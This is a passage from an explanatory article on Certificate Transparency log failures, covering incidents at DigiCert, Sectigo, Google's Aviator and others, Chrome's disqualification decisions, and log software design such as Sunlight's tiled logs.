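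1. The log calculates b = H(0x00 ‖ C2) correctly.
2. One bit of b changes before the log uses it. In Yeti2022, the first byte of the hash should have been 10110111 and became 10110110. Call the damaged hash b*.
3. The log calculates g* = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b*). A hash function turns even a one-bit change in its input into an entirely different output, so g* does not resemble g.
4. The log calculates root* = H(0x01 ‖ g* ‖ h) and signs it.
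5. A monitor downloads C2, which is undamaged, and calculates b, g and the root. Its root does not match the signed root*.

Yeti2022 had more than 65 million entries, so the error changed some twenty hashes on the way from the entry to the root.

Cert Spotter raised the alert at 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, when it could not reproduce the root for the first 65,569,149 entries. Ayer saw the alert the next morning and told the mailing list. Google's monitoring and somebody running the open-source version of Cert Spotter had also detected the problem. Ayer then traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. After DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit", he flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until he got a hash that was in the tree. He described the search in a blog post, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021).

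DigiCert had no way to repair the log. It could not find data to match the damaged hash, and if it had corrected the hash and signed a new root, it would have signed two different roots for the same tree size. If it left the tree alone, monitors could not match the entries to a signed root beyond that point. Nor could anyone prove that the log had included the damaged entry as promised, since the correct hash was not in the tree.

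By contrast, Andrew Ayer recalled in the thread that Cloudflare had been able to repair its Nimbus2018 log. That log had returned entries that did not match its STH, but the tree was sound, so Cloudflare only had to serve the right entries.

Ayer thought a cosmic ray or a similar hardware error was more likely than a software bug. A cosmic ray is a particle from space that occasionally changes a bit in a computer's memory. The hardware explanation is based on a single changed bit in an otherwise correct hash. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

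DigiCert's next log for 2022 certificates was Yeti2022-2. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced that it and Yeti2023 would be retired in October after "unrecoverable database failures". These failures may be the one case of data loss in Ayer's tally.

Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays but does not name either log. Yeti2022 fits his one inconsistent entry. His slides match most failures with their causes, but apart from Yeti2022 and the key compromise, they leave three failures (an inconsistent STH, a data loss and a long outage) and three causes (a cosmic ray, manual administration and an operator's lack of resources) unmatched. The other cosmic ray most plausibly caused the inconsistent STH. That log could be DigiCert's Yeti2025, but the "unrecoverable errors" that ended it could have had many other causes.

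### The exposed key of CT2

On 2 May 2020 an attacker attacked DigiCert's log infrastructure using vulnerabilities that researchers had recently disclosed in Salt, the program DigiCert used to manage its servers from one place. DigiCert concluded that the attacker might have obtained the key that its CT2 log used to sign SCTs. It announced this on 3 May and stopped accepting certificates into the log.

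According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company did not believe that anyone had misused the key, and its three other logs ran on separate infrastructure. It had planned to stop CT2 from signing on 1 May, a day before the attack, but postponed the date because of industry feedback. Closing the log on time would have prevented the exposure only if DigiCert had also removed the key from the servers.

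Someone who steals a log's key still needs a CA to issue certificates. If the thief also controls or deceives a CA, they can use the key to give a rogue certificate an SCT and to sign false STHs that show a victim a tree that does not exist.

Because of the two-operator rule, an attacker with one log's stolen key could not forge all the signed timestamps a certificate needs. Under Chrome's current rules, the keys of two logs with different operators would be enough for a short-lived certificate, even if one of those logs was already Retired.

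Google retired CT2 but kept accepting its old SCTs. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that rejecting them would have broken millions of certificates. Ayer, in his 2021 post on agwa.name, called the decision counter-intuitive but agreed with it. In his view, browsers count SCTs from retired logs only to make CAs use several logs in case one fails, not as evidence that a certificate is public.

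Corey Bonnell noticed that Chrome still counted SCTs that CT2 had issued up to about 24 hours after the attack. O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would not have protected users any better. It would have broken certificates from those 24 hours, even though another recognised log had demonstrably recorded them. He wrote that the date had "always been about" letting CAs include enough SCTs, not about when a log had stopped being trustworthy. That is hard to reconcile with the Venafi case, where Sleevi had moved the cut-off to before the inconsistent STH and accepted that some certificates might fail.

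### Sabre's invalid SCTs

In March 2023 Sectigo's production log Sabre signed SCTs with the key of a test log, Dodo. Browsers rejected these SCTs, which was disruptive but not dangerous. Izenpe's earlier mistake was dangerous because its test log had signed with a production key, so browsers accepted the test log's SCTs.

Sectigo was moving its Sabre log to newer software. The log came back online at 16:30 UTC on 15 March, signing with the wrong key, and nobody noticed until 12:28 the next day. Every SCT it issued in those 20 hours was invalid. A CA could have detected this by checking the signature against Sabre's public key, and could then have requested an SCT from another log. Many CAs did not check, and supplied certificates that browsers rejected.

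To find out which CAs had checked signatures, Ayer's company, SSLMate, examined about 164,000 precertificates that Sabre had logged during the incident and searched all the logs for the finished certificates. *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) reports that 12 of the 35 CAs involved had issued at least one certificate that broke the browsers' rules, so they evidently did not check signatures. Six had issued only valid certificates. SSLMate found no finished certificates from the other 17, so it could not tell whether they had checked.

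The twelve careless CAs accounted for 153,694 precertificates:

| CA | Precertificates logged to Sabre during the incident |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 83,024 |
| Amazon Trust Services, operated by DigiCert | 42,363 |
| DigiCert | 27,367 |
| The other nine | 940 |

SSLMate presumed that all the corresponding certificates contained invalid SCTs, but it could not inspect any that were not logged. DigiCert ran its own logs and operated Amazon's CA, so unfamiliarity with CT did not cause its mistake.

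Cloudflare's customers escaped the problem, even those with certificates from DigiCert. Cloudflare checks every certificate against the browsers' CT rules. If a certificate has too few valid SCTs, Cloudflare gets more from other logs and sends them separately during the connection. One certificate that SSLMate examined contained two valid SCTs, both from Google's logs, and one signed with Dodo's key. Within four minutes Cloudflare had added SCTs from Let's Encrypt and DigiCert. *Sabre CT Log Issued Invalid SCTs* (Ristić, 2023) reports that Chrome's developers had asked two months earlier whether browsers still needed to support separate delivery. Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare had defended it as a way to recover from log failures without replacing certificates.

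### Logs run by distrusted CAs

Three CAs whose logs Chrome eventually dropped had also lost browsers' trust as CAs. In 2015 Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC after a company it had given signing powers issued certificates for Google's domains. In October 2016 they did the same to WoSign and StartCom. Mozilla had found that WoSign backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function and concealed its purchase of StartCom.

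Chrome judged the logs separately from the CAs. It still trusted WoSign as a CA when it rejected the company's first log, a decision Sleevi also announced in *CT News* (2016). Conversely, Chromium's source code for Chrome 57, from early 2017, still lists the logs of WoSign, StartCom and CNNIC as recognised. Its list of disqualified logs includes only Izenpe and Certly, neither of which had been distrusted as a CA.

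A distrusted CA can run an acceptable log because outsiders can check a log's work, but not how carefully a CA verifies its customers. But WoSign's record was a reason for caution, since a log operator can backdate SCTs as WoSign had backdated certificates.

Chrome disqualified the StartCom log and WoSign's second log, citing missing certificates rather than misconduct by the CAs. Korzhitskii and Carlsson do not connect the retirement of CNNIC's log with CNNIC's conduct as a CA.

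### Has any log lied on purpose?

Nobody has shown that any of these logs deliberately deceived its users. After nine years of monitoring, Ayer says that verifiability is meant to catch malicious logs, but that innocent operational mistakes have caused the failures.

The details mostly support him. Izenpe's test log was open to the public at its own address. Venafi's wrong tree coincided with a well-known Amazon outage and omitted only certificates that soon reappeared. TrustAsia's short tree was the size of a two-week-old copy. Anyone could still read the damaged entry in Yeti2022, so the wrong hash did not conceal it.

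StartCom comes closest to an exception. In Chrome's notice of the log's removal in January 2018, O'Brien wrote that some of the missing precertificates had appeared in the log months after their original SCTs. He thought this suggested an attempt to log them retroactively. If StartCom resubmitted them, it knew it had broken its promises and told no one. But anyone can copy a precertificate from one log to another, so the late entries do not prove who submitted them. At worst, StartCom tried to hide its failure to log the precertificates on time. It was not hiding the certificates, because adding the entries made them easier to find.

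WoSign's log also lost certificates, most of them dating from shortly after browsers had distrusted the CA. The timing looks suspicious at first, but two Google logs had included the certificate that Edgecombe investigated, so its absence from WoSign's log did not keep it secret.

A log operator can disclose an incident late without acting in bad faith. Google's Pilot and Aviator logs accepted three certificates with invalid signatures in November 2015. Google completed its internal review immediately but did not publish a report until months later. Hurst (2016), in *INCIDENT RESPONSE*, blamed the delay on staff changes. Richard Salz asked whether Google would ever have published the report if nobody had emailed to ask.

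Some of the evidence that the operators were innocent comes from the operators themselves. Sleevi pointed out that Venafi's log could have issued an SCT around the time of the wrong STH and then left the certificate out of both trees. Venafi denied doing so and offered its server records. Laurie replied that any log could omit a certificate this way at any time.

A log that deliberately served a false STH to a single victim would also be much harder to catch than these logs were. Venafi served its wrong STH to anyone who asked during those two minutes, and nine monitors received it. Google's two monitors missed it because they happened to check just before and just after.

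## Should an honest mistake cost a log its trust?

If the log failures so far were accidents, browser makers have been penalising operators who meant no harm. In the autumn of 2016, people on Chrome's mailing list argued for more than three weeks about whether browser makers should do this. The log was Aviator, which Google operated, so Google had to judge its own log as the maker of Chrome.

### Aviator's backlog

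Aviator usually added a certificate to its tree about 1.5 hours after issuing the SCT. Over three days in mid-October 2016, this delay grew to 26.2 hours, exceeding the 24-hour limit. Google said in its incident report that some clients had created a large backlog in the early hours of 16 October. Ben Laurie confirmed that they had been copying existing certificates into the log in bulk, with no ill intent. The program that adds entries to the tree could not keep up, and a safeguard against too many submissions did not switch on when it should have.

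Five STHs in a row, the first from 14:31 Pacific time on Sunday, included late certificates. The positions listed in Google's report add up to about 182,500 late certificates, slightly more than half of what the log added in those five updates. Google closed the log to submissions at 16:42 to try to avoid a violation, but the first certificates were already late. It reopened the log to precertificates after an hour and to finished certificates after almost five hours, and it announced neither closure.

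The times do not quite fit Google's explanation. The last of the five STHs dates from 20:46 on Sunday, so every late certificate must have reached the log by 20:46 on Saturday, before the surge began. The surge may have delayed these certificates further, but the log had probably been falling behind already.

Aviator lost no certificates, and all the late ones were in the tree by Sunday night. An attacker could have hidden a rogue certificate for at most 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed.

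### Google's log and Google's browser

Ryan Sleevi had to decide what the Chrome team would do about Aviator. A separate team at Google ran the log, and Ryan Hurst, one of its members, stressed that the log did not belong to Chrome. Gervase Markham of Mozilla thought this explained part of the quarrel. In his view, people inside Google saw a log operator asking Chrome whether a rule was reasonable, as any operator might, while outsiders saw Google hold everyone to its rules and then suggest changing one after breaking it.

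At the time, a certificate met Chrome's CT policy only if one of its SCTs came from a Google log, so no other company's log could take Aviator's place. When Sanjay Modi of Symantec asked Chrome to reconsider the rule, Sleevi replied that browsers could not yet check whether log operators kept their promises. Several logs belonged to CAs with serious operational problems, and until such checks existed, Chrome preferred to rely on Google's honesty. Chrome dropped the requirement in 2022, once it had SCT auditing to check all logs alike (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

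Some participants were suspicious because Chrome had already excused Google's logs once that year. RFC 6962 requires a log to verify the chain of signatures on each submission. In September 2015 Google reorganised the error handling in its log software, which then treated an unsupported signature algorithm as a minor problem and accepted the chain. On 16 November Rob Stradling, who then worked for the CA Comodo, privately told Google that its logs had accepted certificates with invalid signatures. Google fixed the fault by the next day. Stradling later counted three such certificates in Pilot's tree, two of which were also in Aviator's.

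The mailing list learned of this six months later, when Peter Bowen posted *Pilot and Aviator RFC compliance* (Bowen, 2016). He considered the breach minor and did not want Chrome to remove the logs, but he noted that Chrome's team had always insisted on compliance with the standards. Iñigo Barreira of Izenpe, which had lost its own log four days before he replied, wrote that Chrome had never recognised any violation as "low impact".

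Sleevi kept both logs. In the thread under Hurst's incident report, he argued that the signature check only protects a log from spam. Chrome's policy would have let a log accept a root he had invented, and he could then have filled the log with certificates for google.com. No browser would trust those certificates, so monitors already had to ignore entries that did not lead to a trusted root. They could ignore badly signed entries in the same way. Downtime worried him more, because an operator showing people different trees can blame the network when asked for a proof.

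His reasoning about the harm is sound, but by ranking breaches by harm, he invited every later operator, including Google, to argue that its own breach was harmless.

### Was the deadline impossible to meet?

Laurie defended Aviator by arguing that nobody could comply with Chrome's policy. If somebody submits valid certificates as fast as possible, a log must either fall behind or reject some, and he read the policy as forbidding both.

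Sleevi was surprised to hear this from him. A log that turned submissions away was having an outage, which the policy permitted as long as the log stayed above 99% availability. Chrome measured availability over 90 days, which allowed about 21.6 hours of downtime. An operator could also stop accepting some CAs' certificates for a while. Laurie admitted he had not thought of this last option, but he believed it went against the intent of CT and preferred a rule letting an overloaded log tell submitters to try again later.

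Pierre Phaneuf thought 21 hours might be too few. Anyone could collect the more than 40 million certificates in other logs and send them all to a newly accepted log. Its operator would then have to choose which rule to break. By Google's figures, Aviator added at most about 35 certificates a second between any two of the five STHs. At that speed, adding 40 million would take 13 days.

Matt Palmer had little sympathy, arguing that Chrome's policy was public, a flood of old certificates was predictable, and an operator could copy the known certificates into a log before opening it. Linus Nordberg agreed. Sleevi was less sure that copying them in advance would be enough, because somebody who controls a subordinate CA could generate 40 million new certificates in private and submit them all at once.

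Nobody had attacked Aviator, although Laurie was right that a determined attacker could overwhelm a log. Google reported that the flood protection failed, and the first deadlines passed more than two hours before anyone closed the log. Bowen pointed out that a log can go offline for a few minutes when its merge delay approaches an internal limit set well below 24 hours.

### Late or offline?

Andrew Ayer thought Chrome should treat the incident as downtime. He compared Aviator with a log that adds a certificate exactly 24 hours after issuing the SCT and then goes offline for 2.2 hours. Monitors first see the certificate after 26.2 hours in both cases, but only Aviator broke the rule on merge delay. Ayer proposed counting as downtime any period in which Aviator should have been able to provide an inclusion proof but could not. Chrome would remove the log only if its availability then fell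 below 99%. Based on the times in Google's report, these periods add up to at most eight and a half hours, so Chrome would probably have kept Aviator.

Ayer also gave stricter advice. He wanted operators to turn submissions away before their merge delay grew, and Chrome to be more tolerant of logs that did so. Browsers reject a rogue certificate if a log refuses it, but if the log accepts it and publishes it late, they trust it while the domain owner knows nothing about it. He also wanted a shorter MMD. Markham calculated that with an MMD of four hours, Aviator's longest delay would have exceeded the limit by 22.2 hours. That was more than the downtime allowance, so Aviator would have failed under Ayer's proposal too.

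Sleevi warned against punishing late merging more severely than outages. An operator about to miss a deadline could take the log offline one second before it, catch up in private, and return three hours later with an STH that has an acceptable timestamp. If Chrome removed Aviator, he argued, it would punish Google for not using this trick and teach other operators to use it. Palmer replied that he would still call this a missed deadline, since nobody outside had seen an STH with the certificate in time. His reading removes the trick's advantage only if Chrome adopts it as a rule, and the dispute over DigiCert's Yeti log two years later showed that Chrome had not.

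### What would removal achieve?

Tom Ritter wanted to give operators two or three chances, depending on the fault. He thought a log that fell behind and caught up half a day later should get a warning, but one with a bug that kept certificates out until somebody noticed should be removed at once. He feared that zero tolerance would discourage organisations from running logs, because Chrome might reject a log they had invested in over one mistake. Stradling had the same fear and asked, "If Google can't comply with the CT Policy, who can?" Walter Goulet of Venafi hoped that overwhelmed operators would get a chance to learn.

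Sleevi did not think that losing a log should damage anyone's reputation, because the designers of CT had expected logs to come and go. Bowen asked what removal was for if the operator could reapply immediately. After an attack on its DNS provider, for example, an operator might change nothing, resubmit the log and be back in 90 days. Sleevi answered that Chrome did not have to accept every log that met the technical requirements, and that a new application needed at least a new key, to put aside any doubts about the old log.

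A new key does help if the log's record is damaged, because monitors can start again with a tree that has only one history. Aviator's record was complete, so a new key would not have helped. Bowen had also suggested that Chrome should consider whether a failure came from the log or its operator, since a careless operator will be just as careless with a new log.

Others wanted Chrome to remove Aviator for reasons that had little to do with the 2.2 hours. Brian Smith said that an MMD of 24 hours already included a generous margin for emergencies. He also thought removal would show how websites coped without a popular log before Chrome required CT for all certificates. If they could not cope, Aviator had become "too big to fail", and he thought it was better to find out early. Smith also argued that Google could more easily resist a government order to tamper with its own logs if Chrome was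 known to apply its rules to them without exception. Laurie objected strongly to removing a log as an experiment.

Markham proposed that Chrome drop Aviator and improve its policy, and that Google restart the log with a new key and reapply. Laurie thought it made no sense to penalize a log under a rule that needed changing. Markham replied that when legislators change an unjust law, courts rarely retry everyone convicted under the old one, and that Google above all should not rewrite a rule after breaking it. Bowen, who had excused the invalid signatures, was stricter this time, recalling that Sleevi himself had described missed deadlines as grounds for disqualification as recently as that June.

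Palmer cared most about appearances. He was trying to raise money for independent logs and kept hearing that CT was "just a Google thing". He said it would hardly matter whether Chrome actually spared Google's logs if people believed it did.

### Chrome spares Aviator, and Google closes it

In *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) announced on 14 November that Chrome would not disqualify Aviator. He considered it unforgivable for a log to show different trees to different people, which outsiders could prove, but thought slow updates to an entry in Chrome's issue tracker mattered only if they kept happening. He conceded that the seriousness of a missed deadline was debatable, but said one such incident did not call for a strong response from Chrome. He argued that a zero-tolerance policy would create more risk for operators than value for users.

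Sleevi rejected the charge of favouritism, but Aviator's team had agreed to freeze the log to answer it. Paul (2016), a member of that team, posted the plan. Aviator would stop accepting certificates at noon on 29 November, then keep signing its tree for another 24 hours so that it could add the last certificates for which it had issued SCTs. Google would then publish a final STH. If anybody later found an Aviator SCT for a certificate missing from the final tree, Chrome would disqualify the log immediately.

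Existing certificates were not affected. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown*, told site owners that Aviator's old SCTs would still count as coming from a current log. CAs had a harder time because a new certificate still needed an SCT from a Google log to meet Chrome's policy, and until Chrome 56 came out in late January, only Pilot and Rocketeer could supply one.

Markham called the decision a good outcome. Google had accepted much of the penalty he wanted, and Chrome had avoided setting a precedent that one late batch of certificates ends a log. Sleevi's defence against the charge of favouritism is easier to judge beside Chrome's other decisions of that year:

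| Log | Breach | Chrome's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certly.IO | Availability below 99% | Removed |
| WoSign's first log | Availability below 99% | Application refused |
| Izenpe | One key signed two trees | Removed |
| Symantec | Responses that did not conform to RFC 6962 | Kept |
| Pilot and Aviator | Certificates with invalid signatures | Kept |
| Aviator | Certificates up to 2.2 hours late | Kept, then frozen by Google |

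Sleevi also mentioned single incidents at Venafi and DigiCert, neither of which had led Chrome to disqualify the company's log. So Chrome had spared competitors' logs as well as Google's. Certly is the hardest comparison, because nobody had accused it of delaying or losing a certificate. Under Ayer's method of counting, though, the two decisions are consistent, because Certly had used up its downtime allowance and Aviator had not.

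### Chrome's rule since 2016

The tolerance Sleevi had described did not extend to inconsistent trees. Four months after citing Venafi as an operator that Chrome had forgiven, he disqualified Venafi's log because a restored backup had caused it to sign a second version of its tree.

When O'Brien announced the retirement of DigiCert's CT2 log in May 2020, he wrote that Chrome responds to nearly every kind of incident as if the operator had acted on purpose, since it cannot tell the difference. Chrome could be this strict because each certificate had SCTs from several logs.

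If Chrome had applied this literally, no log would have survived a missed deadline. Chrome's description of log states resolves most of the contradiction by saying that Chrome retires a log for "serious or sustained" breaches. Only these count as the most severe kind regardless of intent. The team first looks at what happened and for how long, and if the breach is bad enough, it retires the log even if the mistake was honest. Merging entries a few hours late does not necessarily meet this threshold, but DigiCert's logs met it in March 2025, when late merging went on for days.

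The description sets no limit on the number of hours. Under Google Chrome's log policy, the team reviews all available information, including the operator's response, and may then take corrective action. An operator can therefore affect the outcome by how it acts after a failure, even if its good intentions make no difference.

In October 2025, DeBlasio announced that the policy now covered severity in more detail and that Chrome would enforce the new text only for later incidents. Markham and Bowen had wanted Chrome to handle rule changes this way in 2016, while Laurie wanted Aviator judged by the revised policy.

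Ayer assumed the milder reading in May 2026, during the dispute over late entries in a Pending log. "Not all MMD violations lead to log removal," he wrote, and he saw no reason to reject this log.

### Strictness against proportion

Nobody outside Google could check why Aviator fell behind. The clients may have been harmless and the flood protection may have existed, but a dishonest operator would offer the same explanation, so Chrome is right to give such explanations little weight. However, anyone with a copy of the log and the five STHs could confirm that no certificate was more than 2.2 hours late, so a penalty can be based on the length of the delay without relying on the operator's word.

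Outsiders have no such figure when a certificate never appears in the log or the log signs two inconsistent trees. They cannot tell how many other SCTs the log has failed to honour, or who else saw the second tree. Removing the log is safer in these cases, even if the operator is honest. The fatal failures in Ayer's tally fit this pattern.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker. Stradling and Goulet worked for companies with an interest in lenient rules, as Markham hinted when he said he could see why log operators wanted flexibility. Palmer expected clear and equal enforcement to attract operators, and he was at least reporting what potential funders had told him. Neither side could name an operator that had stayed away because of Chrome's severity or its discretion. Some later cases suggest that losing one log does not drive an operator out. Venafi wrote after its disqualification that it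 had already submitted a second-generation log to Google, and TrustAsia replaced one of the two logs it lost in 2020. These cases don't show whether other organisations were deterred from applying, since those that never applied left no record.

Aviator's delay gave a hypothetical attacker 2.2 hours on top of the 24 that the rules already allowed. Sleevi compared this with another delay that browsers tolerated. For roughly three and a half days, a site can keep showing visitors an old signed statement that its certificate is valid, even if the CA has since revoked the certificate. If Chrome had removed Aviator, many certificates would have had only one SCT from a current log, and a second removal would have broken them. The loss of three DigiCert logs within a few weeks in 2025 showed that this risk is real. Freezing a log avoids the risk and stops the log from issuing new SCTs, so it is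 the better response to an operator that has fallen behind but lost nothing. Chrome's ReadOnly state has since made freezing a regular option.

Someone has to decide what is proportionate, and Google's browser team still judges logs that Google runs. The entries that Ayer excused in 2026 came up on the tracker page for Google's log applications. An outsider had both found the breach and argued publicly for leniency. Chrome could depend less on such outsiders if it published a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of late hours per quarter. In 2016 Sleevi said Chrome had left even the 90-day period for measuring availability out of its policy because operators could game precise criteria more easily. By the end of the discussion he agreed that Chrome should be more explicit.

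## Would better log software have prevented the failures?

A browser maker can only respond to an operator's mistake, but whoever writes the log software can sometimes rule the mistake out. In his talk of October 2025, Ayer sorted the 23 failures in his tally by root cause and recommended changes that address the commonest ones:

| Root cause | Failures | Ayer's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous merging | 6 | Store the new tree head before returning an SCT |
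| Unknown, probably asynchronous merging | 4 | The same |
| Unsuitable storage | 6 | Keep the log in fixed files instead of a database |
| Fragile configuration | 2 | A lock that detects a second writer or a reused key |
| Cosmic rays | 2 | None given |
| Manual administration | 1 | None given |
| Insufficient operator resources | 1 | None given |
| Security compromise | 1 | None given |

He estimated that his recommendations would have prevented "12-18 out of 23" failures.

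### Signing first, merging later

A log that merges asynchronously signs an SCT as soon as it receives a submission and adds the certificate to its tree afterwards. If submissions arrive faster than the log can merge them, nothing slows the submitters down, because they still get their SCTs at once. The log then signs SCTs for more certificates than it can add on time. It can also lose a submission between signing and merging. Ayer blames this design for all five MMD violations in his tally and for five of the six unincorporated SCTs, which together make up the first two rows of the table.

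GDCA Log 1 lost two submissions in a restart in August 2018. If the log had withheld the SCTs until it had stored a new tree head, both submitters would still have been waiting when it restarted. They would have received an error and could have tried again or gone to another log. The two certificates would still have been missing from GDCA's log, but nobody would have held SCTs for them.

GDCA's log updated its tree only every ten minutes, though, and a CA will not wait that long for an answer. The designers of CT had chosen SCTs so that CAs would not have to wait for a log's several machines to agree on the order of entries. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) presented a program that avoids this wait by running each log on a single server. Sunlight, which Valsorda developed with Let's Encrypt, collected submissions, merged them once a second, and returned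 an SCT after about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most.

The wait also creates what Ayer calls natural back pressure. A submitter that sends certificates one at a time must wait for the log to merge each one before sending the next, so it slows down when the log does. Someone with hundreds of parallel connections can still overload the log, but the log then rejects submissions instead of signing promises it won't keep.

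A log with one server, however, cannot accept anything while that server is down. Ben Laurie liked the design but thought certificates might need more SCTs to compensate. Valsorda answered that a CA can use another log during an outage, and that existing certificates are in danger only if a log loses its recognition. Chrome's 99% rule allows about 22 hours of downtime in three months, far more than it takes to update or move one server. Only a major incident or a software bug would use that up, and Valsorda thought a system of many machines goes down less often but takes longer to restore. Laurie agreed with that but was less sure about the storage services Sunlight relies on, because he had seen no measurements of their reliability.

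### Tiles instead of a database

Ayer's other main criticism is of general-purpose databases. They let operators change and delete records, which must never happen in an append-only log, and they support many kinds of search that a log hardly needs. The original interface, RFC 6962, does require some searching. Cloudflare explained that it lets anyone request an arbitrary range of entries, or an inclusion proof for any certificate by its hash, so the server needs a database of 5 to 10 terabytes to compute the answers. According to Ayer, Amazon's database service has a limit of 16 terabytes.

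Recovery from a fault is harder with a database. Of the six failures that Ayer attributes to storage, one began with a botched recovery and three were long outages during slow recoveries. In another, a corrupted database led to an unincorporated SCT. In the sixth, two logs were down for days in 2025 because their databases could not serve enough downloads.

The newer interface, static-ct-api, leaves submission almost unchanged but replaces the way monitors read the log. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes the log as a collection of flat files called tiles. A full entry tile holds 256 entries and never changes. To read entry 1,000, counting from zero, a monitor downloads the fourth tile, which contains entries 768 to 1,023. The server only has to send a file, so an ordinary web server or cloud storage service can do the job, and caches can keep copies.

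Merklemap's *Static Certificate Transparency* objects that tiled logs no longer let anyone request an inclusion proof by hash, and that the interface spread because of Chrome's market position rather than review by a standards body. Merklemap has its own log software to promote. Its technical point is correct, but it matters little to anyone who holds an SCT, because an SCT from a tiled log includes the entry's position. Chrome enforces this through Chromium's code, which ignores an SCT from a tiled log if the position is missing. But someone who has only the certificate must search a copy of the log.

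### Sunlight's lock and TesseraCT's wait

Sunlight's protection against configuration mistakes is a small, separate store that holds the log's latest tree head. Whenever the program has merged new entries, it does the following:

1. It computes a new tree head from the last one it knows.
2. It asks the store to replace the old tree head with the new one, provided that the store still holds the old one.
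3. If the store holds a different tree head, the request fails, and the program does not publish its own.

In 2017, Venafi's replacement server loaded an outdated backup. With this lock, the server's first request would have failed, and the log would have stayed offline until somebody restored the right data. Valsorda claimed that an operator could run two copies of Sunlight, restore old files or even reuse a key without permanent damage, as long as nobody tampers with the store. Ayer thinks every log program should have such a lock.

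TesseraCT comes from the Google team behind Trillian, the older database-backed software. *Introducing TesseraCT Alpha* (Boneff, 2025) announced the first test version in August 2025. According to its documentation, published by transparency.dev, TesseraCT is the successor to Trillian's CT server and grew out of the same code. Ayer's slides advise operators not to switch off the component that makes TesseraCT wait for publication before it returns an SCT. One of the documented storage options combines tiles with MySQL, a conventional database.

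An operator can therefore adopt static-ct-api without following either of Ayer's main recommendations. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt wrote in DeBlasio's thread in March 2025 that Sunlight's developers had decided against publishing after signing because they wanted to guarantee that a log would never miss its MMD.

### Twelve to eighteen of 23

Ayer does not say which failures he counted. The first four rows of his table add up to 18, which matches the top of his range. Without the four failures of unknown cause, the total is 14, so he must have doubted others as well to arrive at 12. By his figures, the 18 include 11 or 12 of the 16 fatal failures.

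His argument is strongest for unincorporated SCTs, since a log that merges a submission before issuing its SCT has no gap in which to lose it. Even here, one of the likely cases is uncertain, because WoTrus never convincingly ruled out theft of the key to its second WoSign log, and a thief with the key can sign SCTs whatever software the log runs.

With merge-first software, logs that merged entries late would have refused submissions instead. DigiCert's Sphinx2025h1 and Wyvern2025h1, which were days behind in March 2025, would have turned away many submissions over those days and might have fallen below 99% availability. Refusing submissions is still much better than merging them late, because a CA knows immediately when its submission is refused, and Chrome let DigiCert reopen Yeti2025 after three days without submissions.

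Waiting also would not remove every MMD violation as Ayer defines it. Under the timestamp test he defended in May 2026, a log that merges an entry late has violated its MMD even if it withheld the SCT the whole time, so this harmless delay would still count in his tally.

The storage cases mostly support him. If Venafi had kept its log as tiles in Amazon's S3, it could not have stored a new tree head during the S3 outage of February 2017. It would have issued no SCTs for several hours, then resumed with a single history.

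Sunlight's lock is a less certain remedy for the two configuration failures, because it works only if the production and test systems share one store. Izenpe set up its test log separately, with the production key. If that log had also had its own store, the lock would not have detected the conflict between the two logs. TrustAsia cloned its whole production system for its tests in 2020. If the clone had included the store, it would have compared its tree with its own copy of the record, found that they matched, and signed.

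Ayer also has a stake in the interface he recommends, since he helps maintain it and announced its latest version in *static-ct-api v1.1.0* (Ayer, 2026). His arguments about mechanism do not depend on that role, and 18 is a plausible count of failures that better software would have prevented or reduced to an outage. But this does not mean that logs will have 18 fewer failures in the next ten years. The count reflects the weaknesses of old programs under heavy load, and by October 2025 there had been little time for weaknesses in the new ones to appear.

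### The Tuscolo2026h2 slowdown

The Tuscolo logs, which run on Sunlight, had a first test under load in August 2026. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that somebody well known for copying certificates from log to log had begun submitting to them. Submissions to Tuscolo2026h2 rose from about 20 per second to between 100 and 400. Bulk copying had also preceded Aviator's late merging in 2016 and added to DigiCert's problems in March 2025.

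A tiled log does not need a database for its entries, but it still needs an index to avoid recording the same certificate twice. Sunlight uses a SQLite database for this, and on Tuscolo2026h2 it had grown to 22 gigabytes. The database's memory cache was at its default size of 2 megabytes, so lookups had to go through the slower file system. Each lookup for a new submission held up the merging step. As lookups slowed, the merging step waited for up to 30 seconds at a time, and the queue of submissions filled up.

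At 00:27 UTC on 9 August the log began rejecting most submissions. It accepted only about 25 per second, and some submitters waited up to 80 seconds. An alert went off a minute later. Valsorda slept through it because his phone had run out of battery, so a colleague dealt with the problem alone and spent some time on misleading status messages from old shards. At 00:56 the team blocked the copier's addresses, and the log recovered immediately.

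Valsorda reported that the log had lost no accepted certificates and had merged them all within its 60-second MMD. Monitors could download entries throughout because the tiles do not share a database with submissions. At Yeti2025, by contrast, downloads had delayed merging.

The log's one shortcoming was that, between one and three times, more than 60 seconds passed between consecutive STHs. RFC 6962 expects a log to have an STH no older than its MMD, so these gaps broke that rule, although a log with a 24-hour MMD could not have broken it in half an hour.

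This account comes from the operator, who also wrote Sunlight. Monitors that collect STHs can check the gaps, and anyone holding an SCT from that night can look for the certificate at the stated position. If the report is accurate, Sunlight worked as Ayer had hoped. The overload could have left the log with overdue certificates, but the log lost only half an hour of submissions, about 2% of its downtime allowance for 90 days. The incident also shows that a database problem can still disrupt a log that doesn't need a database for its essential data.

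The team then enlarged the memory cache to 1 gigabyte, gave merging priority over new submissions, and made the program refuse excess submissions before looking them up. The next day the copier returned from other addresses, sending about 225 submissions per second, and merging was faster than before the incident.

### Chrome's one-minute rule

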